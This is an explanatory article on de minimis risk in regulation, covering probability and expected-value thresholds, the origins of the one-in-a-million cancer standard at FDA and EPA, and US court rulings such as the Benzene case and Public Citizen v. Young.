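# De minimis risk: when a danger is too remote to act on

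## What is a de minimis risk?

A de minimis risk is a risk small enough to leave out of a decision. Regulators of chemicals, food and radiation have used the term in risk management, which means deciding which hazards to control and how tightly. Most people apply the idea without using the term. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Martin Smith describes cooking one evening, finding an ingredient missing and wondering whether to drive to the shops. Smith would consider the time, the effort and whether the shops might be closed, but probably not the chance of killing someone on the way.

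NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimated 1.10 deaths for every 100 million vehicle miles in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). At that rate, a four-mile round trip has about a 1 in 23 million chance of killing somebody. This is an average over all drivers and roads, so the risk is presumably smaller for a sober driver on a quiet street.

The name comes from a legal maxim, *de minimis non curat lex*, meaning "the law does not concern itself with trifles." A National Academies chapter, *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, which draws on a 1984 paper by the risk analyst Chris Whipple, gives the example of a police officer who lets off a driver for going one mile per hour over the speed limit. Regulators and analysts held a workshop on the idea in Washington in 1985, and Whipple (1987) collected the papers in *De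 Minimis Risk*. One participant, Richard Guimond, said the maxim should end in *praetor*, the Roman magistrate, because regulators rather than courts were now deciding what counted as a trifle.

### The basic quantities

The probability of an outcome is a number from 0 (it cannot happen) to 1 (it is certain). Its severity is how bad it would be, which an analyst may count in deaths, money or utility (a general measure of how much an outcome matters). Expected value combines the two by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If an accident has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 50 people and otherwise kills nobody, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 50, or 0.5.

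The meaning of "risk" is less settled. In *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), Lundgren and Stefánsson use it to mean probability multiplied by severity. The philosopher Martin Peterson, whose 2002 paper they criticise, uses it to mean probability alone. So does the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose *AirToxScreen Glossary of Terms* defines risk as the probability of adverse effects from a given hazard. A "small risk" can therefore mean either an unlikely harm or one whose probability multiplied by severity is low.

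### Ignoring a risk and accepting it

Someone who accepts a risk has weighed it against the benefits of the activity and decided to go ahead. Lundgren and Stefánsson give the example of a medicine with a very high risk of side effects, which a patient may accept because the expected benefit is great enough. Ignoring a risk, by contrast, means leaving it out of the deliberation from the start, so that nobody weighs it against the benefits.

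The risk analyst Joseph Fiksel makes the same distinction in Whipple's volume. He says people would not object to a new activity whose risk was de minimis, however slight its benefits, but might refuse an acceptable risk if the benefits shrank.

Other advocates of ignoring small risks do not go so far. Cyril Comar, whose 1979 editorial from *Science* opens the same collection, advised ignoring risks of about 1 in 100,000 per year or less, but only after eliminating any risk that has no benefit or is easy to avoid. Under his rule, a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 per year with no benefit would have to be eliminated, whereas a Fiksel-style cutoff of 1 in 100,000 per year would allow it.

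The driver in Smith's example never estimates the chance of a fatal crash, but a regulator usually has to make at least a rough estimate before setting a risk aside as small. Setting it aside saves the regulator the later work of weighing costs, writing a standard and defending it. This may be why *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* recommends thinking of de minimis risks as too low a priority to regulate rather than as acceptable, which avoids the awkward question "acceptable to whom?" Calling a risk a low priority is a weaker claim than calling it acceptable, because an agency that passes over a risk for lack of staff could return to it when it has more staff.

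### Two ways to define "small enough"

Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish two definitions. Peterson's looks only at probability: a risk is de minimis if its chance of happening falls below some limit, whatever would follow if it did happen. (Peterson compares four ways of setting the limit and settles on a deliberately vague one.) The other definition, which they attribute to Fiksel's *Toward a De Minimis Policy in Risk Regulation* (1985), looks at expected value. Write p for the probability, s for the severity, and t and k for the two limits:

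- Probability alone: ignore the risk if p < t.
- Probability times severity: ignore the risk if p × s < k.

The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose t is one in a million and k is one millionth of an expected death, which is equivalent to a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. Smith discusses a one-in-a-billion chance of a nuclear exchange that kills several billion people. That probability is a thousandth of t, so a decision-maker who looks only at probability may ignore the risk. But if the exchange would kill five billion people, the expected number of deaths is five, which is five million times k, so the risk is far too large to be de minimis under the second definition.

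The two definitions can also conflict in the other direction. A 1 in 100 chance of a mild headache is far too probable to ignore under the first definition, but negligible under the second if a mild headache is less than a ten-thousandth as bad as a death.

The choice between the definitions makes no difference when every outcome is equally severe, as with a limit on one person's chance of getting cancer. Two reviewers of Lundgren and Stefánsson's paper pointed out that Peterson need not apply the same probability limit to headaches and nuclear wars. The limit could fall as the stakes rise. If the limit t is inversely proportional to severity s, so that t = k/s, the first definition becomes the second.

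### One person's risk and everyone's

Regulators mostly state their thresholds as individual risk, which is the chance that one exposed person comes to harm over a stated period. That person is often more exposed than most. According to *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007), EPA's test for carcinogenic air pollutants is based on the most exposed individual, while the Food and Drug Administration's test for some food additives is based on a consumer at the 90th percentile of intake. EPA (2019) calculates a "maximum individual risk" at the inhabited location where a pollutant is most concentrated, and separately counts how many people face different levels of risk.

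Population risk is the expected number of people harmed among everyone exposed. If N people each run the same risk p, it is N × p. Population risk can be large even when each person's risk is small. The risk of dying on a single drive to the shops is almost always too small to deserve the driver's attention, yet NHTSA estimates that traffic crashes killed 36,640 people in the United States in 2025.

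*Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* gives a regulatory example. Suppose a hazard gives each exposed person a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year. If 1,000 people are exposed, the expected toll is 0.001 deaths a year, or one death in a thousand years. If the whole US population of the time, 230 million people, is exposed, the expected toll is 230 deaths a year. A regulator who looks only at individual risk would treat the two hazards alike, though it makes sense to spend more on preventing the second.

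Joshua Menkes and R. Scott Frey, in Whipple's collection, give a rule for how the threshold would have to change with population size. They write the exposed population as 10^a, the individual risk per year as 10^b and the expected deaths per year as 10^c, so that a + b = c. If the expected toll stays at one death per thousand years, c is −3. The individual threshold for 1,000 exposed people is then 10^−6, or one in a million. For 250 million people, it is about 10^−11.4, or one in 250 billion. One individual-risk threshold therefore cannot keep the death toll constant across populations of different sizes.

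Small risks can also add up for one person. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* raises the possibility that drinking water could contain hundreds of chemicals, each posing a cancer risk of at most one in ten million per year. If 300 of them were at that limit, a person who drank the water would run a cancer risk of 3 in 100,000 per year, or about 1 in 480 over a 70-year life. The chemicals would count as trivial only because an analyst had assessed each one separately.

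### Per lifetime, per year, per hour

"One in a million" means little without a unit. EPA states cancer risk per lifetime, assuming 70 years of continuous exposure. Flood planners state risk per year. Aircraft engineers count failures per flight hour, and nuclear engineers count accidents per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year.

Converting a lifetime risk into an annual one takes a short calculation. Suppose the chance of harm is the same every year, r, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through T years unharmed is then (1 − r)^T. If p is the risk over the whole period, that must equal 1 − p, and solving for r gives

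r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T).

If the lifetime risk p is one in a million and T is 70 years, the annual risk r is about 1.4 in 100 million, or 1 in 70 million. Dividing p by T gives practically the same answer when the risks are this small, which is why EPA's older *Glossary of Terms* tells readers to multiply an annual cancer risk by 70 before comparing it with a lifetime risk.

Multiplying an annual risk by 70 to get a lifetime risk overstates larger risks. The "100-year flood", which Adler counts among the thresholds in use, is the flood with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year. The chance of seeing at least one in a 70-year lifetime is 1 − 0.99^70, or about 51%, not the 70% that multiplication gives.

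Getting the unit wrong can reverse a comparison. One of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, by Adler's reckoning, limits an average neighbour's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident to 1 in 2 million. That looks twice as strict as the one-in-a-million limit familiar from cancer regulation. But the reactor figure is per year and the cancer figure is per lifetime. Over 70 years the reactor goal allows a risk of about 35 in a million. (The harms differ as well, one being sudden death and the other a case of cancer.)

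When a risk is stated per hour or per machine, the total risk also depends on the number of hours or machines. If each of 100 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident per year, and accidents at different reactors are independent, the chance of at least one accident per year is roughly 1 in 100.

The United States had 341.8 million people in July 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). If a pollutant gave every one of them a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, the population risk would be about 340 cases over 70 years, or about five a year. If the risk were one in a million per year, there would be about 340 cases a year.

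For most real pollutants at the one-in-a-million limit, an estimate of five a year is probably too high. The limit often applies to the most exposed person, and nearly everybody else breathes or eats less of the substance. EPA also bases its cancer estimates for air pollutants on upper-bound figures for potency, so the true risk may be lower and is unlikely to be higher. Still, the expected number is not zero, and Comar observed in the 1979 editorial that the people a one-in-a-million catastrophe strikes have a 100% chance of harm.

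### What people use the thresholds for

Whether five cases a year is small enough to ignore depends partly on what the threshold is for. One use is to reduce regulators' workload. By the 1980s chemists could detect hazardous substances at parts per billion or even per trillion, levels they would have missed a decade earlier, and *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* describes agencies legally required to regulate more substances than they had the resources to handle. A cutoff lets staff set aside the smallest risks and work on the rest. Adler notes that a regulator may ban whatever exceeds the cutoff, or may only then begin a fuller analysis of costs and benefits.

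A court can also use a threshold to limit an agency's power. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a workplace standard for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. *Significant Risk Is Not the Antonym of De Minimis Risk*, by Byrd and Lave, explains that after this ruling an agency had to find a risk significant before it could consider regulating it. An agency that sets its own screening level can still act on a smaller risk if the remedy is cheap, but an agency bound by a requirement like the one in the benzene case cannot, because it must first establish how large the risk is.

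The third use is to state how much risk people may fairly be exposed to. For hazardous waste sites, EPA uses the legal term "acceptable exposure level", which for carcinogens generally means a lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. With this range, EPA is telling people who live near a site how much risk they can be asked to bear, and saving the agency time is a poor reason for asking them to bear it.

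At the 1985 workshop, Richard Ayres objected that numbers chosen for the first purpose would end up serving the third. Ayres thought a formal de minimis policy would lend undeserved moral legitimacy to the creation of small risks. Whipple's summary of the discussion adds that this legitimacy might influence the courts and limit compensation for people who were harmed. That could weaken one of the policy's own safeguards, because Fiksel had listed lawsuits among the possible means of managing risks below the cutoff. The policy's supporters said little about compensation, except that nobody was likely to prove what had caused an injury when the risk was that small.

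## Where did the one-in-a-million cancer standard come from?

No experiment can measure a one-in-a-million cancer risk directly. A laboratory would need about a million animals to expect a single extra tumour, and it could not tell that tumour from the ones animals get anyway. Toxicologists instead give a few dozen or a few hundred animals doses far above those people are exposed to, so that a carcinogen produces enough tumours to detect. To estimate the risk at the much lower doses found in food or air, regulators need a mathematical model, and models that fit the animal results about equally well can give widely different estimates at low doses.

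An animal test that finds no tumours doesn't rule out a substantial risk. Suppose 100 animals eat 1 milligram of a chemical per kilogram of body weight every day of their lives, and none develops a tumour. If the true risk at that dose were 4.5%, there would still be a 1 in 100 chance of this result, because 0.955^100 is about 0.01. The test therefore shows, with 99% confidence, only that the risk is below 4.5%, which is 45,000 times one in a million.

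### From a risk to a dose

In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961), Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan of the US National Cancer Institute argued that nobody could say which doses were safe without first naming a permissible level of risk, since no experiment can demonstrate absolute safety. They chose 1 in 100 million and called it "virtual safety". They described this number as arbitrary, along with their 99% confidence level and their rule for extrapolating to low doses.

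Mantel and Bryan assumed that animals differ in how much of a carcinogen they can tolerate, and that the logarithm of the tolerated dose follows a bell curve. Any risk then corresponds to a distance below the centre of the curve, measured in standard deviations. A risk of 4.5% is 1.695 standard deviations below the centre, one in a million is 4.753 and one in 100 million is 5.612. They also assumed a "slope of one", which means that each tenfold cut in dose moves the risk one standard deviation further below the centre. They chose a shallow slope to be cautious, because the risk then falls slowly as the dose falls.

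In the example, lowering the risk from 4.5% to 1 in 100 million takes 5.612 − 1.695 = 3.917 tenfold cuts in dose. Dividing the test dose by 10^3.917, or about 8,300, gives a permitted dose of about 120 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram per day.

The linear no-threshold model needs less arithmetic. Risk falls in proportion to dose and reaches zero only at zero dose. To get from 4.5% to one in a million, a regulator divides the dose by 45,000, which leaves about 22 nanograms. Here are the permitted doses for both models and both risk levels, all calculated from the same test:

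| Lifetime risk | Mantel-Bryan, slope of one | Linear no-threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 million | 120 ng per kg per day | 0.22 ng per kg per day |
| 1 in a million | 870 ng per kg per day | 22 ng per kg per day |

The choice of model can affect the permitted dose more than the choice of risk level does. Under Mantel-Bryan, permitting a risk 100 times higher raises the dose only about sevenfold. Switching to the linear model at a risk of one in a million cuts the dose about fortyfold. A regulator who made both changes would appear to have relaxed the standard a hundredfold, but the permitted dose would be less than a fifth of its original level.

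Regulators had both a biological and a statistical reason to prefer the linear model. In *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s* (2018), the biostatistician Kenny Crump recounts how scientists came to think that a mutation in a single cell could start a cancer. If so, a substance that causes such mutations probably has no harmless dose, and its risk could rise in proportion to exposure. Researchers had also shown that the linear model could be relied on to give an upper limit on risk at low doses, while the Mantel-Bryan method could not.

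The true risk may be lower than the upper limit, though. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once estimated that the sweetener saccharin caused somewhere between zero and 1,200 cancer deaths a year.

### Residues in meat

American regulators first used the one-in-a-million standard to answer a question about laboratory equipment. The Delaney Clause, passed in 1958, forbids food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. In 1962 Congress made an exception for drugs given to livestock, such as the growth-promoting hormone DES, as long as an FDA-approved test found no residue in the meat, milk or eggs.

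In *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985), Richard Cooper, FDA's chief counsel from 1977 to 1979, explains why this was hard to apply. Every chemical test has a limit of detection, so a chemist can report only that no residue turned up above that limit. Requiring proof that the meat contained no residue at all would have disqualified every drug, while accepting any test would have let a crude one pass almost everything. FDA instead started from a level of risk and required a test sensitive enough to detect any residue that would pose more than that risk.

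FDA published its first version in the Federal Register (1973). It adopted the Mantel-Bryan method and gave 1 in 100 million as an example of the risk, calling the resulting dose "an arbitrary but conservative level of maximum exposure". Mantel and Bryan had assumed a slope of one, but FDA proposed to estimate the slope from the animal data and use the lower 90% confidence limit. With a slope of two, the permitted dose in the example above would be about 11,000 nanograms instead of 120.

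Few people eat turkey kidneys every day, so the proposal also called for FDA to adjust the limit for each food, based on the people who ate the most of it. If a drug treated a disease that affected at most 10% of animals, FDA would put a consumer's chance of continuous exposure at 0.1. It could then allow a risk of 1 in 10 million under continuous exposure and still hold the consumer's actual risk at 1 in 100 million.

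In a February 1977 notice, FDA raised the permitted risk to one in a million, still using the Mantel-Bryan method. It judged a risk of that size insignificant for public health and pointed out that the average American's chance of dying in a motor vehicle accident was about 1 in 4,000 per year. The comparison understates the gap because the cancer risk is for a lifetime and the accident risk is for a single year. Over 70 years, the accident risk comes to about 1 in 58.

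Many commenters had objected that 1 in 100 million was needlessly strict, and in its March 1979 proposal FDA agreed that it kept useful products off the market with little gain to health. The agency wanted the highest risk level that would not significantly increase human cancer, so that farmers and manufacturers could use the drugs and additives Congress had meant to allow. Outside suggestions had ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. FDA said it was difficult to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and took the stricter number.

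Joseph Rodricks, an FDA scientist at the time, credits the number to Peter Barton Hutt, then the agency's general counsel. In Rodricks's memoir, *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019), Hutt proposes one in a million together with the linear model. The official record suggests the two changes came separately. The 1977 notice kept Mantel-Bryan, and the National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* describes a later switch to a linear method, citing the 1979 proposal. With a slope of one throughout, the permitted dose in the example would have risen from 120 nanograms to 870, then fallen to 22. So FDA may have ended up with a stricter rule than the one commenters had called too strict, though the effect on any real drug would have depended on its estimated slope.

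FDA took another eight years to settle the rule. It was still revising it in October 1985, according to Cooper, partly because most manufacturers could not realistically supply the data and laboratory methods it required. In the meantime, the agency used the one-in-a-million figure in other decisions, allowing lead acetate in hair dye in 1980 partly because the estimated lifetime cancer risk was well below that level. FDA's final rule of 31 December 1987 made the figure binding for livestock drugs.

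### How agencies used cancer estimates

By then other agencies were estimating cancer risks as well. Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, reviewed 132 federal decisions to see whether the size of a risk predicted what an agency did about it. They used Federal Register notices and supporting documents to collect the estimates officials had at the time. These covered the lifetime risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed and the expected cancer deaths per year. They left the estimates uncorrected because they wanted to know how officials had responded to them.

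For chemicals that reached the general public, agencies acted in every case where the most exposed person's lifetime risk was above about 4 in 1,000. They took no action below one in a million, apart from one FDA decision. Travis and colleagues called risks in the upper range *de manifestis*, meaning so obviously large that agencies regulated them almost regardless of cost.

The reviewers found that both limits fell as population risk rose. Where the expected number of cancers was small, agencies always acted on risks above about 4 in 1,000 and never acted on risks below 1 in 10,000. The upper limit fell to about 3 in 10,000 as expected deaths approached 250 a year. The lower limit fell to one in a million for exposures that reached the whole US population.

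The limits varied with the expected number of cancers, not the number of people exposed. A chemical can reach 200 million people and still cause few cancers if each person's risk is tiny. Among 58 decisions with figures for both individual risk and population size, Travis and colleagues found no strong correlation between population size and the likelihood of regulation. Sadowitz and Graham (1995) later summarised the review as finding a role for population size, which blurs the distinction between people exposed and expected cancers.

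EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from elemental phosphorus plants, even though the most exposed neighbours faced a lifetime risk of about 1 in 1,000. It conceded that it might well have regulated them if individual risk had been the only criterion, but it decided not to because of the low number of expected deaths and other factors such as cost.

Still, agencies adjusted for population far less than Menkes and Frey's constant-toll rule would require. A risk of 1 in 10,000 among 10,000 people means one expected cancer. To keep the expected toll at one for the whole country, the lower limit would have had to be 1 in 230 million rather than 1 in a million.

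Agencies seemed to decide the cases between the two limits by cost. They regulated a substance when saving a life cost less than about $2 million and left it alone when it cost more. Travis and colleagues had cost figures for only 23 chemicals, so this is a rough pattern.

The two shifting limits are also based on a narrow set of decisions. Only six dated from before 1980, so the set mostly reflects the Reagan administration. The reviewers added 19 workplace decisions because they had no other data on small groups facing high risks. They could not count substances that officials had set aside without publishing an estimate, and some of those may have posed risks above the lower limit. According to the reviewers, agencies had generally agreed on one in a million before 1980, whatever the population. All the decisions that fell below the new lower limit came after 1983.

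### EPA's two steps

Later in 1987 a federal appeals court forced EPA to set out its reasoning for air pollutants. The case was about vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make PVC plastic. The Clean Air Act told EPA to protect the public with an "ample margin of safety". The court held that EPA had to decide what level of risk was safe without considering cost, and could consider cost only when adding the margin.

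EPA responded with a general policy that set a number for each step, according to the National Academies. Under the first step, a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person might be acceptable. The margin of safety, added in the second step, should then lower the risk to one in a million or less for as many people as possible.

If a factory exposed its nearest neighbours to a risk of 3 in 10,000, and 50,000 people in the wider area to risks above one in a million, EPA would normally require it to bring the neighbours' risk down to about 1 in 10,000 whatever the cost. EPA would then consider further controls, such as a filter that might bring 40,000 of the 50,000 people below one in a million. It could require the filter or decide that it was too expensive. If EPA didn't require it, the factory would comply with the law while thousands of people lived with risks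 above one in a million. EPA has also refused to treat 1 in 10,000 as a fixed limit that applies everywhere.

The main House and Senate clean air proposals of 1989 would have used numerical risk levels to decide how strict emission standards should be, according to *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals* (Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, 1992). The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act kept a number only as a trigger for further regulatory work. If pollution controls still leave the most exposed person with a lifetime risk of one in a million or more, EPA must consider whether a stricter standard is needed.

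EPA uses the same range for hazardous waste sites. Under Superfund, the federal clean-up programme, site managers start from a goal of one in a million if no other standard is adequate, but they can settle on a less strict goal within the range.

### The number in use

Kelly (1991) found it hard to imagine a criterion more widely used in US environmental legislation than one in a million, which was applied to everything from incinerators and groundwater to pesticide on apples. But Rosenthal and colleagues point out that no guideline ever made it a universal standard. Agencies often permit higher risks. A 1988 study cited by the National Academies found that, after regulation, 70% of regulated carcinogens still posed an estimated lifetime risk above one in a million, and 30% posed a risk above 1 in 10,000. The FDA accepted a risk of about 1 in 10,000 for fish contaminated with PCBs (persistent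 industrial chemicals), partly because the chemicals were so widespread and partly because fish is a useful source of protein. The World Health Organization used 1 in 100,000 for drinking water. As Turner (2011) reads it, the 1996 US pesticide law is stricter and allows a risk of no more than one in a million from residues in food.

The livestock drug rule is still in force. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* gives the December 1987 rule as its source. FDA called a public hearing for March 2022 on residues of one such drug, carbadox, which farmers give to pigs in their feed (FDA, 2022).

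Under the rule, FDA sets the permitted concentration of a residue at the level corresponding to a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million in the test animals, as it explained in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002). It assumes that the same concentration in the human diet would not significantly increase people's cancer risk.

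## When may a US agency ignore a small risk?

A US agency needs legal authority to ignore even a one-in-a-million risk. Agencies get their powers from Congress, so that authority depends on the statute. Under many laws, an agency may exempt trivial cases if it can show they are trivial. Under the workplace safety law, the agency must show that a risk is significant before regulating it. A few laws ban a hazard however small the risk.

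Suppose a chemical gives everyone exposed to it a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 50,000. An agency that may exempt trivial risks would struggle to call this one trivial, since it is 20 times one in a million. But the workplace agency might be unable to regulate the same risk, because it would first have to prove it significant.

### The power to exempt trifles

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, set out agencies' power to exempt trivial cases in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979). The Clean Air Act required large new or modified sources of pollution in areas with clean air to pass a review before construction, and EPA had exempted some of them from parts of that review. Judge Harold Leventhal wrote that courts should be reluctant to read a statute so literally that it requires "pointless expenditures of effort". Unless Congress has been "extraordinarily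 rigid", he wrote, an agency can probably make exemptions where regulation would "yield a gain of trivial or no value".

To ignore a small risk, the agency has to prove that the gain from regulating it would be trivial. It cannot use this power to avoid regulation that would do some good but cost more than that good is worth. If a rule would prevent one death every ten years at a cost of $500 million, an agency might reasonably think the money better spent elsewhere, but it could not call the benefit trivial. It could reject the rule because of its cost only if a statute let it weigh costs against benefits.

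Leventhal treated a shortage of money, staff or time as a separate ground for exemptions, which he called administrative necessity, so saving staff time is not the main purpose of the de minimis power. An agency that asks for a necessity exemption in advance, because it predicts that it will not cope, has an especially heavy burden of proof. The court sent EPA's exemption back and warned that the agency's authority was narrow.

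Agencies sometimes win these cases. In *Ober v. Whitman* (2001), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, let EPA exempt minor sources of fine particles from controls in its air quality plan for Phoenix. The judges found nothing in the Clean Air Act that explicitly prohibited the exemption.

### The duty to show a significant risk

The workplace rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Since 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm). In 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm.

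Researchers had shown that benzene caused leukaemia in workers who breathed large amounts of it, but the evidence at 10 ppm or below was thin. OSHA applied its general policy on carcinogens, which was to assume that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as was feasible for industry. It did not estimate how many workers would die at 10 ppm.

OSHA expected its new benzene limit to cost employers about $266 million for equipment, around $200 million in first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that. The limit would reduce benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers. An industry witness calculated that it would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. By that estimate, the recurring costs alone would be about $100 million per death prevented, some fifty times the $2 million that seemed to be agencies' cutoff in the review by Travis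 and colleagues. OSHA rejected the witness's estimate but offered none of its own.

The Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. No opinion had a majority, but Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main one. The statute defines a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens reasoned that "safe" cannot mean free of all risk, because people drive cars and breathe city air without thinking of either as unsafe. Before setting a new limit, OSHA therefore had to find that a workplace posed a significant risk and that the limit would reduce it.

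Stevens added that OSHA had applied its own policy inconsistently. Under that policy, OSHA assumed that no level of exposure was safe, which implied that some workers would be at risk even where benzene was below 0.5 ppm. But OSHA did not require monitoring or medical examinations in those workplaces.

Stevens gave two examples to explain what "significant" meant. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapour with 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant.

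The two risks are closer than the millionfold gap between these figures suggests, because the water figure is for a single drink and the gasoline figure is for regular exposure. Someone who had eight drinks of the water every day for 70 years would run a total risk of about 1 in 5,000, a fifth of the risk in the gasoline example. This makes the examples less helpful for deciding how small a risk an agency may ignore.

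Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion that contains these figures. OSHA nevertheless adopted one of them as a benchmark, and has since treated a 1 in 1,000 risk of death over a 45-year working life as significant. It has not said how small a risk must be to count as insignificant. The benchmark equals about 1 in 45,000 per year. It is also a thousand times the one-in-a-million lifetime risk that EPA and FDA often use, so a risk that would lead EPA to consider a stricter air standard could be far below the level at which OSHA is confident of its authority.

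### What the other justices said

Chief Justice Warren Burger joined Stevens's opinion and wrote separately to say that OSHA had authority to leave "insignificant or de minimis risks" alone, citing *Alabama Power*. "Perfect safety is a chimera," he wrote. But he thought the agency, rather than the courts, should decide which risks were significant, and admitted it was hard to say how precisely OSHA had to quantify them.

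Justice Lewis Powell agreed that OSHA needed to find a significant risk, but did not think it always had to quantify that risk. He would also have required a standard's costs to be reasonably related to its benefits. Stevens left that question open, and in 1981 the Court decided that the statute did not impose this requirement.

Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought Congress should have decided whether to disregard the statistical possibility of future deaths because preventing them costs too much, a question he considered one of the hardest a decision-maker could face. Instead, Congress had told OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible", which he thought was so vague that it unconstitutionally handed the choice to the agency. He would have struck down that provision for substances with no known safe level.

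Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, said that Stevens had invented the significant-risk requirement. A more specific part of the statute told OSHA to set the standard that best ensured, as far as feasible, that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health". Congress had already limited that instruction to material harm and feasible protection, and the dissenters saw no reason for the Court to add another limit.

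### Does the rule favour inaction?

Marshall also objected that the requirement would leave workers unprotected when the science was uncertain. If an agency must prove that a risk is probably significant but the evidence is too weak to show how large it is, the old limit stays in place.

Leukaemia caused by benzene can take from two to more than 20 years to appear. The 10 ppm limit on benzene was only seven years old when OSHA replaced it, so nobody could yet have studied people who had spent whole careers under it.

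The best evidence at low levels came from a Dow Chemical study of 594 workers. Three had died of leukaemia, against an expected 0.2, although none seemed to have been exposed to more than 9 ppm of benzene. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths in only about 1 in 870 such groups. But all three had probably worked with other possible carcinogens, and the researchers found no leukaemia deaths among colleagues with much higher benzene exposure. They concluded that the study did not prove a link at low levels.

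Powell's opinion partly answers Marshall's objection. The statute requires OSHA to use the "best available evidence". Powell took this to mean that OSHA must estimate a risk if it can, but may rely on the weight of expert opinion if no known method gives a reasonable estimate. The four dissenters agreed that missing numbers should not prevent OSHA from acting, so five justices held this view. Stevens also allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions about a carcinogen if reputable scientists supported them, and wrote that the significance requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket".

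The law sometimes allows OSHA to regulate without a numerical estimate of the risk, but doing so would not be easy. OSHA would need substantial evidence that a reasonable estimate was impossible, and companies opposed to a rule can hire experts to produce an estimate, as they did for benzene. Powell found the question close but concluded that OSHA had not proved its case.

OSHA might have done better to accept the industry witness's estimate and argue that even this showed a significant risk. Two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers is a risk of 1 in 90,000 per year, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is half of Stevens's one-in-a-thousand example. The estimate is an average across actual exposures, which were often well below 10 ppm, so someone who worked at the full 10 ppm would presumably have faced a higher risk. Stevens considered whether OSHA had meant to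 argue from the industry's estimate, but found that it had never said so.

In 1987 OSHA set the limit at 1 ppm again, this time with its own risk estimates. It estimated that workers exposed to 10 ppm over a working lifetime had a nearly 1 in 10 chance of dying from leukaemia, compared with about 1 in 100 at 1 ppm. If those estimates were roughly right, the ruling delayed protection against a very large risk by seven years. Marshall's objection therefore seems strong as a point about delay, and stronger still for chemicals that scientists have studied less than benzene. Even at the new limit, the risk was about ten times the one-in-a-thousand benchmark. OSHA can use the benchmark to help show that it may regulate a risk, but it can reduce that risk only as far as is feasible.

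### When Congress rules out exemptions

The Delaney Clause left agencies much less discretion. In 1960 Congress extended it from food additives to colour additives, barring any dye that induces "cancer in man or animal".

In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, even though both caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists had put the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA considered any risk below one in a million small enough for a de minimis exception.

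The consumer group Public Citizen sued and won, although the D.C. Circuit accepted the estimates and agreed that the risks were trivial (*Public Citizen v. Young*, 1987). Comparisons from the cosmetics industry helped persuade the judges that the risks were trivial. Eating one peanut every 250 days would carry a one-in-a-million lifetime risk if each peanut contained as much aflatoxin (a mould toxin) as FDA allowed. So would spending 17 hours a year in Denver instead of Washington, because Denver's altitude exposes people to more cosmic radiation.

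All these comparisons are about individual risk. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had used the red dye and faced the worst-case risk, it would have been expected to cause about 27 cancers over their lifetimes. On the same assumptions, the orange dye would have had about a 1 in 80 chance of causing a single case. These are upper limits, since many people would never have used the dyes, but they suggest the case for ignoring the orange dye was much stronger.

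The D.C. Circuit still ruled against FDA, "with some reluctance", because it thought Congress had been rigid enough to rule out an exception under *Alabama Power*. The statute told FDA to consider several factors, such as probable exposure, when judging other hazards, but a finding that a substance caused cancer in animals led automatically to a ban. Some scientists had asked Congress in 1960 to let officials approve carcinogens in minute amounts that were probably harmless, and the House committee had refused.

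The judges could see why Congress might have chosen an absolute rule. Cancer alarmed the public, and several members of Congress thought that colour additives had little value. Congress could also change the law if the science changed. An exception would have added to the agency's work, since FDA had to complete both the animal tests and a detailed risk assessment before it could call the risks trivial.

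But the ban could make people less safe. The judges described a manufacturer that could not use a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of one in 20 million and switched to a dye that was toxic in another way, with a risk of one in 10 million. The switch would be legal and would double the risk.

After the lawsuit began, FDA also argued that a dye could cause cancer in laboratory animals without "inducing cancer" in the legal sense. The judges rejected this argument as a restatement of the same exception.

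### The Delaney Clause and pesticides

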